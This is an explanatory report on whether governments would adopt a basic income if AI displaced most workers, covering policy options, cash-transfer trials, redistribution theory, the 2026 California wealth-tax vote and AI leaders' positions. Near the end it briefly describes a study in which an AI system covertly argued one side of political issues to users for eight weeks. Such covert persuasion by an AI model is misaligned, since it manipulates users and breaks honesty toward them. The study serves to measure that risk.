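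Under a job guarantee, the government hires anyone who wants to work at a fixed wage. It can give them work that private companies neglect, such as looking after parks or visiting lonely pensioners, and private employers have to offer at least as much to attract staff. The government could still provide jobs when nobody else was hiring, but machines might be able to do many of them better. A job guarantee would also be expensive. If 80 percent of the labor force took full-time jobs at $15 an hour, their wages would cost about $4.2 trillion a year, slightly more than a basic income of $1,000 a month for every American. The government would also have to pay for supervisors and materials.

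In a slow transition, wage insurance, retraining and better unemployment benefits therefore seem a better use of money than a basic income. But a government would not know at the start whether the transition would be slow. It could begin with targeted benefits and loosen the conditions as the share of adults with a job fell, which is roughly the path Roubini described in November.

### What economists prefer

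The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also favor targeted help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether the United States should adopt six policies. The last column shows the economists' median estimate of how each policy would change labor force participation by 2030.

| Policy | Economists for | Economists against | Public for | Change in participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
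| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year | 72 percent | 20 percent | 79 percent | +0.5 points |
| Unemployment benefits of 75 percent of former pay, plus wage insurance | 62 percent | 18 percent | 64 percent | None |
| Federal program to speed up AI | 56 percent | 17 percent | 45 percent | None |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for adults | 37 percent | 38 percent | 48 percent | −2 points |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 31 percent | 46 percent | 55 percent | None |
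| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour | 14 percent | 57 percent | 57 percent | +1 point |

Economists were almost evenly split on a basic income. The paper states that "nearly half" of them opposed it, but its own figures show 38 percent against and 37 percent in favor. Opponents mainly thought that people would work less and that the 15 percent value-added tax proposed to pay for it would reduce spending. Economists disagreed most clearly with the public over the job guarantee, which many economists dismissed as make-work.

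These ratings are of little help in deciding what to do in the future Roubini predicts. Respondents gave them without being told how fast AI would advance, and the median economist expects more than half of adults to have a job in 2050 even if progress is rapid. Some respondents doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid automation. One thought that $1,000 a month would discourage work less in that scenario, since the country would be much richer. The economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation by 2 points if AI advanced rapidly, instead of 1.

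### The AI Layoff Trap

All these policies except the electricity tax and the AI program help people after they lose their jobs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition leads companies to lay off too many people, so many that their own shareholders lose money.

Suppose ten companies sell to the same customers, including their own workers. Each worker earns $50,000, and AI can do the job for $20,000, so a company saves $30,000 by replacing a worker. That worker gets $10,000 in benefits and spends $40,000 less than before. If all ten companies share the lost sales equally, the company that replaced the worker loses only $4,000 and comes out $26,000 ahead.

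But the other nine companies have the same incentive. If each replaces one worker, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000 in sales, so all ten end up $10,000 worse off. A company that kept its worker would do even worse, because it would lose sales from its rivals' layoffs without saving anything. An agreement not to replace workers would be unstable because every company would gain by breaking it. A monopoly would not have this problem, since it would bear the whole loss of sales.

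A basic income would not change a company's decision to replace workers. If everyone received an extra $12,000, all ten companies would sell more, but replacing a worker would still save $30,000 and cost the company $4,000 in sales. A tax on profits would not change the decision either, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

Paying only people who lose their jobs would help, because it would reduce the sales lost from each layoff. Retraining would help for the same reason if it led to new jobs. Charging a company $36,000 for each job it automates, which equals the sales that the other nine companies lose, would make it take the full loss into account. In this example, no company would then replace any workers.

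Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose their assumptions to isolate this effect. They model a single industry of identical companies that decide once how much to automate. In the basic version, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. With more realistic assumptions about wages and owners' spending, the excess automation shrinks but usually doesn't disappear. They caution that their result doesn't cover every kind of basic income.

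The model also leaves out much of what makes automation worthwhile. It measures incomes in dollars, so it understates the benefit to customers when AI increases output and prices fall. It has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending drops. If people who lost their jobs soon found better-paid ones, companies would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

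The trap may matter less in the end state Roubini predicts than during the transition to it. If AI became so cheap that each replacement saved $45,000 in the example above, all ten companies would gain even after losing $40,000 in sales, and only the workers would be worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more productive AI can make the problem worse, because companies also automate to take customers from one another, but only if some tasks remain costly to automate. If every task were cheap and easy to automate, the companies would choose full automation even if they could coordinate.

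An automation charge would have much the same drawbacks as a robot tax. It makes most sense as a temporary way to slow automation while people are losing jobs faster than they find new ones. People who had already lost their jobs would still need an income, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see a basic income as a complement to the charge.

### What people do with the money

More than 150 guaranteed-income programs have operated in the United States since 2018, according to The 19th (2024), but they have mostly served people with low incomes. The table shows five of the best-known cash programs from the United States and elsewhere.

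| Place | Recipients | Payment | Duration | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes | $1,000 a month | Three years from 2020 | One to two hours a week less |
| Germany | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | Three years from 2021 | No clear change |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2017 and 2018 | About six more days in a year |
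| Kenya | All adults in 44 villages | About $22.50 a month | 12 years from 2018 | No overall drop in the first two years |
| Alaska | Nearly all residents | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Since 1982 | No overall change, but more part-time work |

The American trial has the most detailed results. The research nonprofit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman founded, studied 1,000 randomly chosen people who got $1,000 a month and 2,000 others who got $50. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent.

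In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that recipients became 4.1 percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group. They earned about $1,800 (5 percent) less a year, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. A household that received an extra $11,400 a year earned roughly $3,200 less, so it was still about $8,200 better off.

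Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They took longer to find new jobs, but those jobs were no better. They showed more interest in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services.

The effects on health were disappointing. Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but the improvement faded in the second and third, according to a report quoted by Futurism. Recipients were also more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they could afford to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. But OpenResearch later found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. These are modest benefits for $36,000 a person, although it is also good in itself for poor people to have more money to spend and more free time.

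The results from Germany were more encouraging. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, saved much of the money and were more satisfied with their lives. But with so few recipients, the researchers could easily have missed a drop of an hour or two a week like the one in the American trial. The German participants also had middle incomes and lived without a partner, so they may have been less inclined to cut their hours.

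In Finland, recipients kept the payment if they found a job, while other unemployed people could lose benefits. Recipients worked slightly more, but the government changed the rules for unemployed people in 2018, so it is hard to tell whether the payment was the reason. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. Only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered, so respondents may not have been typical.

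Kenya's trial comes closest to a real basic income because it covers whole villages and lasts 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that after two years, recipients were working as much as people in villages without payments, but more of them worked for themselves. People who expected 12 years of payments had started more businesses than people who expected only two, although both groups had received the same amount by then. People may use money differently when they can count on it, so short trials may not show how they would respond to a lasting basic income.

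Alaska's dividend lasts even longer, but it is small. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely explanation is that some people worked less while Alaskans' extra spending created jobs for others. A trial that pays a thousand people scattered across two states can't detect jobs created this way.

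None of these programs shows what would happen in a society with little work. Participants lived among people with jobs and could usually look for work themselves. In most cases the payments were too small to live on or lasted only a few years, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund them. The trials are useful for judging a basic income today, and they suggest most people would keep working.

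The main worry about these results would also matter much less in the future Roubini predicts. When one person in the American trial stops working, the economy loses what that person would have produced. If machines did most of the work and millions of people were looking for jobs, someone else would take the opening.

### The dignity of work

Roubini raised a different objection in 2022. He told Daniel that people don't want to live on a welfare check forever, because they come to feel like "parasites" and want "the dignity of work". He imagined them playing video games and taking drugs, and said this was already happening.

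There is good evidence that unemployment hurts people in ways that money doesn't fix. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men through the 1980s and found that losing a job reduced their satisfaction with life far more than the lost income could explain. In a refugee camp in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly gave some people paid work and others the same amount of cash without work. The paid work improved well-being substantially more than the cash alone did. Two thirds of those with work were willing to continue for a while without pay.

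Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from falling short of what other people expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they retired and were no longer classed as unemployed, though their daily lives hardly changed. Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt people in Britain less where more of the people around them were also out of work. If most people had no job, there might be little shame in it.

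Shame is only part of the problem. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their wages at once. Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that people withdrew from village life and borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read. They were also desperately poor, so Marienthal does not show how people would fare with a comfortable income. Jahoda concluded that a job also gives people a daily routine, contact with others and a shared purpose, which a basic income does not itself provide.

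People may not need a full-time job to get these benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues studied about 70,000 people in Britain and found that up to eight hours of paid work a week brought most of the improvement in mental health that comes with a job. If unemployment reached 80 percent and everyone shared the remaining work equally, each person would have about eight hours a week. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs instead suggest phasing out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and don't much enjoy their jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute cites their argument as a case for managing the change instead of resisting it.

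A job guarantee could help people who miss having a job. A trial that began in Marienthal in 2020 offered work to every resident who had been unemployed for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes, more structure in their days and more contact with other people. The trial was small, and the participants had chosen to take the jobs.

Roubini's objection is a strong argument against a future without work, but it gives little reason to oppose a basic income. If machines had already replaced workers, withholding the payment would not restore their jobs. People would still lack the dignity of work, and they would also have no money.

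## Would governments be forced to pay a basic income?

Nothing would strictly force governments to pay a basic income. If most voters in a democracy lost their jobs, the government would very probably pay them something, but the payment could be small, temporary or conditional. The owners of the machines would have a reason to oppose anything larger, and the money to do so.

Roubini calls redistribution inevitable. For him to be right, people have to need a basic income, and governments have to be able to afford one and decide to pay it. Governments often leave needs unmet even when they could afford to meet them. For example, about one in twelve people in the United States, one of the richest countries, has no health insurance.

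### Redistribution or revolution

In 2022 Roubini told Daniel that AI would enrich the owners of capital and highly skilled workers while everybody else lost. Every time inequality had reached that level, he said, "it led to civil war and revolution", so governments would have to tax the winners and pay the rest. He doubted that either side would accept this, but by July 2026 he was saying that redistribution would come in one form or another.

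This is historically wrong. Just before the First World War, the richest 1 percent of people in Britain owned about 70 percent of the country's private wealth, yet Britain had no revolution. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel traced inequality back to the Stone Age and found that it could stay high for centuries and that most peasant revolts failed. When inequality fell a long way, the cause was nearly always a war that mobilized the whole population, a revolution, the collapse of a state or a plague.

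Scheidel's work supports Roubini's link between violence and redistribution. But Roubini expects governments to redistribute in time to prevent violence, whereas in Scheidel's account peaceful reform seldom reduced inequality much, and the big reductions came after catastrophes.

A basic income, though, could keep everyone fed and housed in a country that remained extremely unequal, and governments have made concessions of that size in peacetime. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions, partly to draw workers away from the socialists, whose organizations he had banned.

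People who lose out may also express their anger by voting for populist parties. Roubini said in 2022 that desperate people were voting for the extreme right or the extreme left. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare benefits have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting toward populist parties. If the reason is that people want status and purpose as well as money, a basic income might not bring the calm that Roubini expects from it.

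### When the rich give way

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson worked out when a threat of revolution leads to redistribution, most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a revolt destroys part of the economy and the rebels share what remains. Revolt is therefore worthwhile if the rich receive a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy.

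Suppose an economy produces $100, of which the owners of machines get $90 and everyone else gets $10. If everyone else revolted, they would destroy half of the economy and take the remaining $50. The owners can prevent the revolt by handing over $40, which leaves them with $50 instead of nothing. This is a simplified version of Roubini's argument. But the owners can also pay for soldiers and police, and if repression costs them $20, they will choose it over handing over $40.

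A threat of revolt also tends to pass, and the rich can then break their promises. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave ordinary people the vote instead of only giving them money. The vote made promises of future redistribution believable, because the people who wanted it could now pass the laws themselves.

Americans can already vote, so a jobless majority could vote for a basic income without having to threaten anyone. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's 1981 model shows how strong the pressure could be. If average income is $100,000 and the typical voter earns $60,000, a 1 percent income tax that the government pays out equally gives that voter $1,000 and costs them $600. If the typical voter earns nothing, they pay none of the tax and should support raising it until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that revenue falls.

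In practice, democracies redistribute less than this. Income inequality in the United States has risen since 1980, yet the top federal income tax rate has fallen from 70 to 37 percent. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that neither high inequality nor a wider right to vote reliably led governments to tax the rich heavily. Mass conscription did, because people thought it unfair for the rich to profit from a war that others had to fight, but that reason would not apply to a war fought by drones.

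Acemoglu and Robinson argue that when democracy threatens to cost the rich a lot, the rich have more reason to overthrow it, or to keep elections and spend heavily on influencing the results. Mass unemployment would increase both what the unemployed could gain from redistribution and what the rich could lose.

### When nobody needs workers

The most direct challenge to Roubini's argument is that the people who need a basic income would have less power to demand one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them to do the work, pay taxes, and staff the army, the police and the bureaucracy. If machines take over these roles, citizens lose the influence each one gave them.

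A strike puts no pressure on employers if machines can do the strikers' jobs. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Automated weapons might fire on a crowd when soldiers would refuse to, and better surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it starts. In the example above, repression might then cost the owners $5 instead of $20.

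Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and depend little on their citizens. In one of their scenarios, people still receive a basic income and live well, but have less and less say in how the country is run. Redistribution could even make this worse, because a government that provides nearly everyone's income has great power over them. Acemoglu similarly objects in Quartz that a basic income is like the "bread and circuses" Roman rulers used to placate the masses instead of giving them opportunity and political power.

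The Gulf oil monarchies suggest that governments can keep supporting citizens who have little power. They tax their citizens lightly and provide generous services and public jobs, though few citizens have much say in government. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. This supports Roubini's prediction, since fear of revolt led the government to spend more on its citizens. But the foreign workers who do most of the private sector's work in the Gulf get few of these benefits, so the rulers provide only for the people they choose to include.

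| View | What makes governments redistribute | Prediction if most voters have no job |
|---|---|---|
| Roubini, 2022 | Fear of revolution | The government taxes the winners and pays everyone else |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | Votes, or a threat that costs more to suppress than to buy off | Large payments, unless the owners undermine democracy |
| Scheidel | War, revolution, state collapse or plague | Peaceful reform leaves inequality high |
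| Kulveit and colleagues | Dependence on citizens' work, taxes and service | Payments are possible, but citizens lose the power to protect them |

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies to the pessimists that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. American pensioners are good evidence for this. Most don't work, so they can't strike, and no government depends on them to fight. Yet Social Security is the largest federal program, and politicians rarely dare to cut it. Roubini gave the reason in 2022, when he complained to Daniel that old people vote for policies that help themselves while the young tend to stay at home.

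Pensioners have advantages that an unemployed 30-year-old would lack. They paid into the system for decades, so other voters think they have earned the money, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day. Even so, votes seem to count for more than Kulveit and colleagues allow, at least as long as elections remain fair. That will be tested when the trust fund runs out, by 2032, because pensions will then be cut automatically unless Congress acts. If Congress let that happen to the country's most reliable voters, it would be hard to believe that a basic income for everyone else is inevitable.

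### What happened in 2020

The United States has had one brief period of mass joblessness in recent times, when the pandemic eliminated about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020. Congress responded within weeks, without any threat of revolution. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a package that included $1,200 for most adults and larger unemployment benefits, and two further rounds of payments brought the total to $3,200 per adult.

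In 2021 the government also paid most families up to $300 a month for each child. Child poverty fell to a record low, but the payments stopped after six months because Congress did not renew them.

Congress can agree quickly to pay nearly everyone when a disaster is sudden and clearly nobody's fault, but it is less willing to keep paying. It also borrowed the money for the checks, which avoided a fight over taxing the winners, as Roubini's plan requires. Job losses from AI would probably build up over years, and early on many voters would still have jobs and might blame the unemployed for not finding work.

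### Is the United States "already on the way"?

Roubini thinks the change has begun. In July he said "We're already on the way," according to Ma. BigGo Finance reported that he went further in November, saying the country was "already in that world" and citing means-tested benefits, the 54 percent top tax rate in New York City, executives' gifts to Trump Accounts and growing talk of wealth taxes.

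Means-tested benefits are weak evidence that governments would pay a basic income, because most have conditions that a basic income would not. An American adult with no job, children or disability can get about $300 a month in food stamps, but generally for only three months every three years unless they work or train for at least 20 hours a week. The Earned Income Tax Credit goes only to people with earnings. Someone permanently replaced by a machine would get very little from either program.

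The 2025 tax law made these conditions stricter. It extended the food stamp work rule to people aged 55 to 64, and from 2027 it will require many adults on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. According to an article published by ITEP, a tax research group, recent federal changes will raise health costs and food insecurity in California, while billionaires were among the largest individual beneficiaries. Quartz puts the law's tax breaks for businesses at about $1.1 trillion over ten years.

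New York's tax rate doesn't help Roubini's case much either. A high tax rate shows how much the government takes from the last dollar a rich person earns, but not who gets the money. The top federal rate alone was 91 percent for most of the 1950s, when the United States had no basic income.

### California's billionaire tax

The talk of wealth taxes led to a vote in California in November 2026. Voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, as Hwang (2026) reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure could undo the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

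The campaign illustrates what Acemoglu and Robinson say about the rich and elections. The union behind the tax expected it to raise $100 billion. Opponents spent $378 million, which was more than ten times what supporters spent but less than 0.4 percent of what the tax was expected to raise. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt were among the large donors. The owners of AI could afford to spend far more against a national tax that threatened to take a tenth of GDP from them every year.

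The tax failed partly because of money, but also because Governor Gavin Newsom and several groups allied with the Democrats opposed it, arguing that a one-time tax would not fix the state's finances. Opponents also warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. A national tax would be harder to avoid by moving.

Even if the measure had passed, it would not have brought California much closer to a basic income. It reserved 90 percent of the money for health care and the rest for education and food assistance, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. If the state had instead paid out the money in cash, each Californian would have received a one-time payment of about $2,500.

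The taxes that did pass are better evidence for Roubini, because they show that voters in some states are willing to tax the rich more. On the same day, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, voters in Colorado adopted higher rates for higher incomes, and voters in California extended an existing tax on high earners. The legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also approved new taxes that year on people with incomes above $1 million. ABC News reports that the money in Washington and Colorado will go to education, health care and other services, so those taxes redistribute income without creating a basic income.

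### Laws, proposals and polls

The United States is not close to enacting a federal basic income. It came nearest in 1970, when the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's plan to guarantee a minimum income to families with children, but the Senate did not pass it. A current bill by Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman would fund only a trial, in which 10,000 people would receive enough each month to rent a two-bedroom home. Martin Ford, who supports a basic income, told Quartz that getting one through Congress would be "extraordinarily difficult".

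Since 2023, at least four states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota) have barred their cities and counties from running guaranteed-income programs. A state can't block a federal payment, but these laws show how firmly many Republican politicians oppose giving people money without a work requirement.

In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45 percent of Americans favored a federal payment of $1,000 a month for every adult and 54 percent opposed it. About two thirds of those under 30 were in favor, while nearly three quarters of those over 65 were against. In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel, 48 percent of the public supported a similar payment, which suggests that AI has not yet changed many minds. Both groups answered when jobs were plentiful, and opinion could shift quickly if that changed.

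AI companies might try to influence that opinion through their own products, but one field experiment suggests this would be difficult. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Americans used an AI system that covertly argued for one side on issues including basic income, and their views had hardly changed after eight weeks.

Politicians elsewhere seldom propose compensating people for jobs lost to AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Of the proposals for responding to AI's effect on work, 55 percent were to promote or invest in AI, 22 percent to regulate or restrict it, and 21 percent to train workers. Only 2.3 percent were for compensation, which includes unemployment insurance and shorter working hours as well as basic income. Radical-right parties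 mostly favored promoting AI, although workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them.

These speeches predate any mass job losses, so they are weak evidence of how parliaments would respond to 80 percent unemployment. They do show that few politicians are preparing for it, since even in 2026 fewer than 1 percent of speeches dealt with AI and work.

Britain's supposed plan was also only a minister's suggestion, and no scheme appears to have followed. Jason Stockwood, the investment minister, said the country would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land those industries that go away", with some sort of basic income and a way for people to retrain. The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit from AI* reported that a basic income was not official government policy. Eastern Eye also called it an idea rather than a policy, and added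 that Stockwood had stopped calling for a wealth tax since joining the government.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, has a national basic income. In November 2025 it began paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months to help with living costs and persuade people not to emigrate. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States set up partly as compensation for nuclear tests. The program was not a response to AI, and the government did not have to tax those who profited from AI to fund it.

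Iran came closer to a basic income that people could live on. In late 2010 it cut subsidies for fuel and bread and began paying cash to nearly everyone so that people would accept the higher prices. The payments started at more than a quarter of the median household's income. But a government that feels forced to start paying can still let the payment shrink in value. Iran left the amount unchanged for years while prices soared, and the money lost most of its value.

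### What technology leaders want

Sam Altman has moved away from basic income toward shared ownership. He expressed mixed views in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Theo Von. Quartz quotes him as "still" being "kind of excited" about basic income, while *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him as saying he "used to be really excited" and now wanted everyone to have an ownership share in what AI creates. On 30 April 2026, he told The Atlantic that he no longer believed in a basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he now favors public wealth funds or giving people a share of computing power.

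Altman has also become less sure that people will need the money. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now, according to TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, and he thinks he underestimated how much people value dealing with one another at work.

Elon Musk wants the federal government to pay people more than a basic income. In April 2026 he wrote that a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal check, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argues that machines will produce so much that the payments won't cause inflation, according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026). Economists have criticized the plan, according to *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026). Rents could still rise, and so could other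 prices if the checks started before production increased.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports a basic income only under certain conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that he had called on governments to tax AI companies to pay for one. In the essay that the article covered, he wrote that this would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced demand for labor on a large scale. For a milder scenario, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance.

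President Trump said in June 2026 that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune (2026). He thought the companies would agree and the public would "become very rich". A voluntary gift would spare Congress a fight over taxes, but the companies would decide how much to give and whether to keep giving.
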